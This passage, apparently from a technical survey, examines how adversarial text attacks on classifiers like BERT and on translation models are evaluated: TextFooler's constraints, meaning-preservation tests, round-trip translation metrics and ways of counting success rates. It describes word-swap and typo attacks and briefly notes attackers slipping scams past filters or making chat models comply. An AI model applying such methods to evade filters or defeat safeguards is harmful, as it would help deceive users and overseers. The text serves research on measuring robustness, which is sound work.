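The researchers then tightened TextFooler's constraints without changing its search. TextFooler compares vectors for the swapped words and for the texts as a whole, and rejects a change if either similarity is too low. Based on further surveys, the researchers raised the minimum to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole texts. They also rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. These are the results against BERT, where MR is a set of short film reviews and MNLI is an entailment dataset like SNLI:

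| Dataset | Meaning rating, original constraints | Meaning rating, strict constraints | Success, original constraints | Success, strict constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. Strict filters also reject good texts, and the researchers didn't measure how many, so these results don't show that only 5% to 15% of the original attacks were valid. Most of the drop came from the minimum word-similarity requirement. Without it, the success rate rose to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar check added less than two points.

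Preserving the meaning is also a stricter requirement than preserving the correct label. In another of TextFooler's successes, "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction". The new phrase is odd and means something slightly different, but it isn't negative, so the classifier made a real mistake. Conversely, if a classifier has to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

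Different constraints had also distorted an earlier comparison between the two attacks. TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate than Alzantot and colleagues had, but TextFooler accepted replacement words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack required at least 0.75. Morris and colleagues then ran both searches on MR under the same constraints. The genetic search succeeded slightly more often, 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, but it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

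A better search method can improve the altered texts as well as produce more successful attacks. Yoo and colleagues compared search methods that replaced words in Yelp reviews with others that had similar vectors. On the reviews that every method had attacked successfully, beam search with a width of eight changed 3.2% of the words and raised perplexity by 20%, while visiting the words in random order changed 8.2% and raised perplexity by 59%. Beam search also had a higher success rate, 42.7% against 29.9%.

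Checking altered texts with a language model is now cheaper than surveying people. Guo and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, which gave the original label to 66% of the short reviews altered by LBA. If GPT-4o mislabels 8.5% of all reviews, as it seemed to do with the unaltered ones, then about 69% of the altered reviews still deserved their original label, and LBA's success rate would fall from 90.7% to about 63%. This estimate may be too low, because strange synonyms can mislead GPT-4o as well as BERT. A language model is therefore most useful as a validity check when people have labeled a sample of the same altered texts.

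### Comparing the damage to the input and the output

Translation has no fixed label to check. Michel and colleagues propose that an untargeted attack should preserve the meaning of the source text and destroy the meaning of the translation. Otherwise an attacker could change "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" and count a correct translation of the new sentence as a successful attack.

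To apply this rule, they combine two numbers. One is the similarity $s_{\text{src}}$ between the original and altered source texts. The other is the relative damage $d$, the share of the translation's original similarity to the dataset's answer that the attack removes. An attack succeeds if

$$s_{\text{src}} + d > 1, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad d > 1 - s_{\text{src}}$$

The translation has to lose a larger share of its similarity than the source text does. An unaltered text has a similarity of 1 and damage of 0, so the two add up to exactly 1.

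Michel and colleagues tested three versions of their gradient attack, each replacing three words per sentence. The first could use any word in the vocabulary, and the second only the ten words with the vectors nearest the original word's. The third swapped neighboring letters inside a word, or repeated the last letter if that didn't work, to produce a misspelling outside the model's vocabulary. In the French question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the first version replaced "Pourquoi" with the word for "building", the second with the word for "interrogate", and the third with the typo "Puorquoi", the only one of the three that preserves the question's meaning.

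These are the average chrF results for a recurrent network translating whole words from Czech to English:

| Permitted swap | Source similarity | Relative damage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.701 | 0.254 | 0.955 |
| Swapped letters | 0.827 | 0.241 | 1.068 |
| Ten nearest words | 0.781 | 0.150 | 0.931 |

The version of the attack that could use any word did the most damage to the translation, but it fails the test because it reduced the source text's similarity by more (0.299) than the translation's (0.254). Swapping letters did almost as much damage while changing the source much less.

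The same pattern held across all 12 combinations of language, architecture and vocabulary. The average sum was between 1.03 and 1.10 when the attack swapped letters, and between 0.91 and 0.98 when it was limited to the nearest words. When the attack could use any word, the average exceeded 1 in only one combination, by less than 0.01.

#### Whether chrF measures meaning well enough

The test depends on the similarity measure, so Michel and colleagues compared three of them with human ratings. People rated 900 pairs of French source sentences and 1,200 pairs of English translations from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning in well-formed sentences). Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. The table gives each measure's correlation with these ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement.

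| Measure | French source sentences | English translations |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| METEOR | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| BLEU | 0.415 | 0.357 |

chrF did best in both languages, although its lead over METEOR in English was too small to be statistically significant. Even so, a correlation of 0.586 means that chrF accounts for only about a third of the variation in the French ratings. For texts with swapped letters, the correlation was just 0.383, so the measure is least reliable for the attack that came out best.

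chrF may also favor that attack. A typo such as "Puorquoi" keeps most of the character sequences that chrF counts, while a good synonym may keep none. Measured with METEOR, the nearest-word attack preserved the Czech and German source texts better than the letter-swapping attack, which reverses the order in the table.

The measure can also miss obvious damage. In one French sentence, two typos changed the translation from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The month disappeared, but the new output's chrF score against the dataset's translation ("This is from July, 1969") was at least as high as the old one's, so the measured damage was zero.

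A high sum can hide a change in the source's meaning. An altered text with a source similarity of 0.2 and damage of 0.9 scores 1.1, although the source now means something else. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers and using the sum only when a single figure is necessary. Setting a minimum for source similarity would also help, but choosing it takes care. Michel and colleagues found that 90% of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 0.78. This doesn't mean that 90% of pairs above 0.78 keep their meaning, since adding "not" to a long sentence can reverse its meaning while barely lowering chrF.

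### Translating the output back

If an attack changes the meaning of the source even a little, the dataset's translation is no longer the right reference. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Chinese sentence about "high and new technologies" having promoted development in several regions. The attack changed the subject to "high-level leadership", and the model translated the new subject correctly, but BLEU against the dataset's translation fell from 39.2 to 2.9 out of 100. The model left out America both before and after the attack.

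This example would also pass the test by Michel and colleagues if BLEU were used to measure both source similarity and relative damage. The similarity is 0.61 and the damage is 0.93, for a sum of 1.54.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for a new reference by translating the output back into the source language. Let $f$ be the victim model, $g$ a second model that translates in the opposite direction, and $s$ the BLEU score. They measure the effect of the attack as

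$$E(x, x') = s\big(x, g(f(x))\big) - s\big(x', g(f(x'))\big)$$

The altered text $x'$ is compared only with its own round trip, so a correct translation of a changed sentence should score well. Subtracting this score from the original's round-trip score accounts for the losses that translation causes without any attack. An attack succeeds if $E$ reaches a chosen threshold, provided that the alteration is small and the victim model translated the original sentence well.

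The method can also catch an error that a comparison with the old reference misses. In October 2020, Google translated a sentence about winning an election into Chinese, then gave the same translation after a user changed "win" to "lost". Comparing the new output with the original translation shows no damage, but translating it back produces a sentence about winning, which contradicts the altered input.

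Zhang and colleagues used this score to guide their attack, which replaced 20% of the words. Against a transformer translating from Chinese to English, the attack lowered the round-trip BLEU score by 57.5 points on average, a relative fall of 95.6%. An older method that picked positions and replacements at random lowered it by 48.6% in relative terms.

#### Blaming the wrong translator

When a round-trip translation is poor, the error could have come from either of the two models. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that changed the Chinese word for "huge" to one for "light". The victim model translated the new sentence well, but the backward model garbled it when translating back into Chinese. The round-trip test counts this as a successful attack on the victim model.

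As with judges of chat replies, the risk is greater when the same score also guides the search. Zhang and colleagues tried to make the backward model reliable by training it further on the datasets that supplied their Chinese test sentences. This probably improved its reconstructions of the original sentences more than those of the altered ones, which would make the attack look more damaging.

Lai and colleagues add a round trip that starts from the translation. Writing $y$ for the dataset's translation and $y' = f(x')$ for the output after the attack, they require

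$$\frac{s(x, g(f(x))) - s(x', g(f(x')))}{s(x, g(f(x)))} > \beta \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s(y, f(g(y))) - s(y', f(g(y')))}{s(y, f(g(y)))} < \gamma$$

The left-hand condition is the round-trip test expressed as a relative fall. The right-hand condition tests whether $y'$ is largely preserved after translation into the source language and back. If it is, the backward model has probably translated $y'$ correctly, so the victim model must have caused the fall measured on the left.

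| Victim model's translation of the altered text | Backward translation | Single round trip | With the added condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Success | Success |
| Wrong | Wrong | Success | Usually rejected |
| Right | Wrong | Success, wrongly | Usually rejected |
| Right | Right | Failure | Failure |

These are the expected results, and the second row shows a drawback of the method. If both models make a mistake, the attack on the victim model was real, but the added condition usually rejects it. Lai and colleagues also acknowledge that the new round trip ends with another translation by the victim model. A mistake in that translation can make the test reject a valid attack.

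Both tests can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose the victim model translates "light", meaning not heavy, as the word for a lamp, and the backward model turns that word back into "light". Neither test detects the error. Errors are more likely to cancel out when the two models learned from the same data.

For English-to-French translation, the added condition removed about 10% of the candidates. For Chinese-to-English, Lai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, so a relative fall of just over 1% in the round-trip score was enough to meet the threshold. Ordinary variation in wording can cause a fall that small.

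Their main evidence for the method is that stricter values of $\gamma$ selected texts that the victim model translated worse. Its BLEU score was 11.2 without the condition and 8.0 with $\gamma = -10$. They measured this against a new reference for each altered text, made by changing the matching phrase in the dataset's translation, such as "support" to "oppose". But $\gamma = -10$ requires the new output's round-trip BLEU score to be more than 11 times that of the dataset's translation. Since BLEU can't exceed 1 on a 0-to-1 scale, the dataset's translation must score below about 0.09. The condition therefore selects sentences with unusual references, which could account for some of the drop in BLEU.

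### Counting successes

The same results can give several success rates, depending on what the evaluator does with texts that the model already got wrong. In their paper on TextAttack, Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences. It was right on 77.30% of test sentences without an attack and 2.23% under TextFooler. If the attack skips the sentences that the LSTM already misclassifies, its success rate is

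$$\frac{77.30 - 2.23}{77.30} = 97.1\%$$

Dividing by all the sentences instead gives 75.1%. Counting the skipped sentences as successes gives 97.8%, which is 100% minus the accuracy under attack.

These figures differ more for less accurate models, and the choice between them can change which model looks more robust. The next table compares the LSTM with a version that Morris and colleagues trained on texts altered by TextFooler. The typo attack introduces small spelling mistakes. The success rates are calculated from the accuracies with the formula above.

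| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, TextFooler | Success, TextFooler | Accuracy, typo attack | Success, typo attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 77.30% | 2.23% | 97.1% | 59.01% | 23.7% |
| Trained on altered texts | 61.85% | 29.63% | 52.1% | 52.60% | 15.0% |

The typo attack succeeded less often against the retrained classifier, but the ordinary classifier still got more sentences right under attack. The retrained classifier had made more mistakes before the attack, so it had fewer correct answers to attack. Someone choosing a classifier to deploy should look at accuracy under attack as well as the attack's success rate.

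Invalid texts affect both the attack success rate and the accuracy under attack. Suppose a classifier labels 773 of 1,000 reviews correctly, an attack flips 751 of those labels, and people judge the new label correct for 300 of the altered reviews. The attack then has 451 valid successes in 773 attempts, or 58%. Removing the 300 invalid texts from the attempts as well would give 451 out of 473, or 95%, but the 58% better measures how often the attack works. The classifier's accuracy under attack rises from 2% to 32%, because it was right about the 300 reviews whose meaning had changed.

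Checking validity only after the search can make an attack look weaker than it is. The search stops at the first text that meets the goal, which may be invalid even when a few more queries would have found a valid one. Morris and colleagues avoided this in their stricter version of TextFooler by applying the constraints at every step.

### Why success rates for different goals can't be ranked

Suppose an attack on a translation model alters 100 sentences. Ninety-five of the translations change in some way, 60 lose at least a quarter of their chrF score, 20 contain a serious factual error and three contain the word the attacker wanted. The same outputs give a success rate of 95%, 60%, 20% or 3%, depending on the goal.

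TextFooler's 97.1% success rate against the LSTM and Seq2Sick's 89.4% against the translator measure different goals, so they aren't evidence that sentiment classifiers are less robust than translators. TextFooler only has to change a single label, while Seq2Sick has to change the word at every position in the translation. An added word at the start can do that by shifting the other words, without making the translation any worse.

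Attacks are even harder to compare when they permit different changes to the input. The benchmark by Yoo and colleagues showed that these differences can greatly alter the success rate even when the goal is the same. If two attacks differ in both their goals and their permitted changes, we can't tell from their success rates alone which difference caused the gap.

Using the same formula for both tasks doesn't solve the problem. Michel and colleagues suggest extending their sum to classifiers by setting the damage to 1 if the label becomes wrong and 0 otherwise. Any attack that flips the label then scores above 1 as long as the altered text has some similarity to the original, so the motorbike review would pass easily. They note that the threshold would need to change for classification, and no value would obviously make the two tasks equally hard.

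Some goals can also be met with little help from the attack. In tests by Wu and colleagues, random edits removed the chosen word from over half of the translations. A 60% success rate for a search would be modest by comparison, but it would be impressive for a goal that random changes almost never meet. Reporting the rates for unaltered and randomly altered texts would help readers tell these cases apart.

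The targeted success rate cannot exceed the untargeted rate if the evaluator measures both on the same outputs. For goals where neither implies the other, a fairer comparison would run each attack on the same texts with the same constraints and query budget, then test all the final outputs against every goal. This would show, for instance, how often an attack designed to lower BLEU also causes factual errors.

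### When an attacker doesn't care about the original meaning

One objection to all these checks is that a real attacker may have no reason to preserve the meaning of the original text. A spammer doesn't need a message to closely paraphrase an earlier one. In the malicious nonsense attack by Wallace and colleagues, unreadable input was part of the aim.

Morris and colleagues accept that constraints should depend on the situation. Someone distributing an illegal document can make obvious changes to it, because the people downloading it know about the changes and want the content anyway. But someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker has to keep the grammar correct.

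These attackers still have to preserve something. If a scam message becomes an honest newsletter, it will get past the filter, but the scammer has gained nothing. The relevant constraint is whatever the attacker needs the text to do:

| Purpose | What the altered text must preserve |
|---|---|
| Getting a scam past a filter | The request to the victim, in a form they can follow |
| Getting a copied essay past a plagiarism checker | The content and correct grammar |
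| Making a chat model comply | Enough of the request for the reply to be useful |
| Measuring a classifier's mistakes | The correct label |
| Training a more robust model | The correct label or translation |

For the first three purposes, an attack can be harmful even if it gets a low rating for preserved meaning. With a chat model, the judge can compare the reply with the original request rather than with the altered prompt, although the result is then only as reliable as the judge.

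The objection fails for the last two purposes. If the correct label has changed, a new prediction is not evidence of a mistake, and training on the text with its old label teaches the model something false.

Michel and colleagues measured this effect by training translation models only on altered source texts, paired with the original translations. Trained on unaltered texts, their Czech-to-English model scored 44.2 chrF on normal test sentences. Training with unrestricted word swaps lowered this to 41.4, and training with swapped letters lowered it to 43.7. Training with unrestricted swaps also didn't protect against letter-swapping attacks, which cut chrF by 24.1% for the original model, 26.0% after training with unrestricted swaps, and 16.5% after training with swapped letters. The last drop is smaller partly because the model was trained and tested on the same kind of change.

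Training on an equal mix of normal and altered texts removed most of the harm to ordinary translation. The model trained with unrestricted swaps then scored 43.7, and the one trained with swapped letters scored 44.6, slightly above the original.

Training on valid altered texts may not be enough to make a model more robust. TextFooler produced 7,382 altered texts for training from 9,595 film-review sentences, while the stricter version produced only 825. When Morris and colleagues added each set to BERT's training data, TextFooler's texts slightly lowered its accuracy on normal reviews and the stricter version's texts slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. The stricter set was about a ninth the size of the other, so this experiment can't separate the effect of better texts from the effect of having fewer of them.
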